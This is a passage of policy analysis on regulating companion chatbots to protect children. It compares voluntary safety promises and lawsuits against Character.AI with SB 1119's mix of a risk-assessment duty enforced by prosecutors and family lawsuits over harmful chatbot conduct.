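Safety by Design relied on promises, and Civitai could leave a promised check unfinished for months without a penalty. The lawsuits against Character.AI put more pressure on the company, but they came after children had allegedly suffered serious harm, and they depended on families willing to sue. Liability deters a company less if it has little money to lose, and a bankrupt one may be unable to pay the next family that wins.

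SB 1119 combines the two approaches by requiring a risk assessment before release and allowing lawsuits afterwards, but it connects them only weakly. Families can sue under the law if a company breaks the rules on crisis response, time limits or harmful conversations and a child suffers actual harm as a result. Only public prosecutors can enforce the assessment requirement, so families cannot sue under the law over a poor or missing assessment.

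The law leaves companies' other legal duties in place, so a family might still argue in court that a chatbot had a design defect. If the company's assessment had identified the danger and the company had released the chatbot without a reasonable safeguard, the assessment would be strong evidence against it. This gives companies a reason to fix the problems they find, but also a reason to describe them vaguely, so prosecutors and auditors will need to check whether the assessments are candid.
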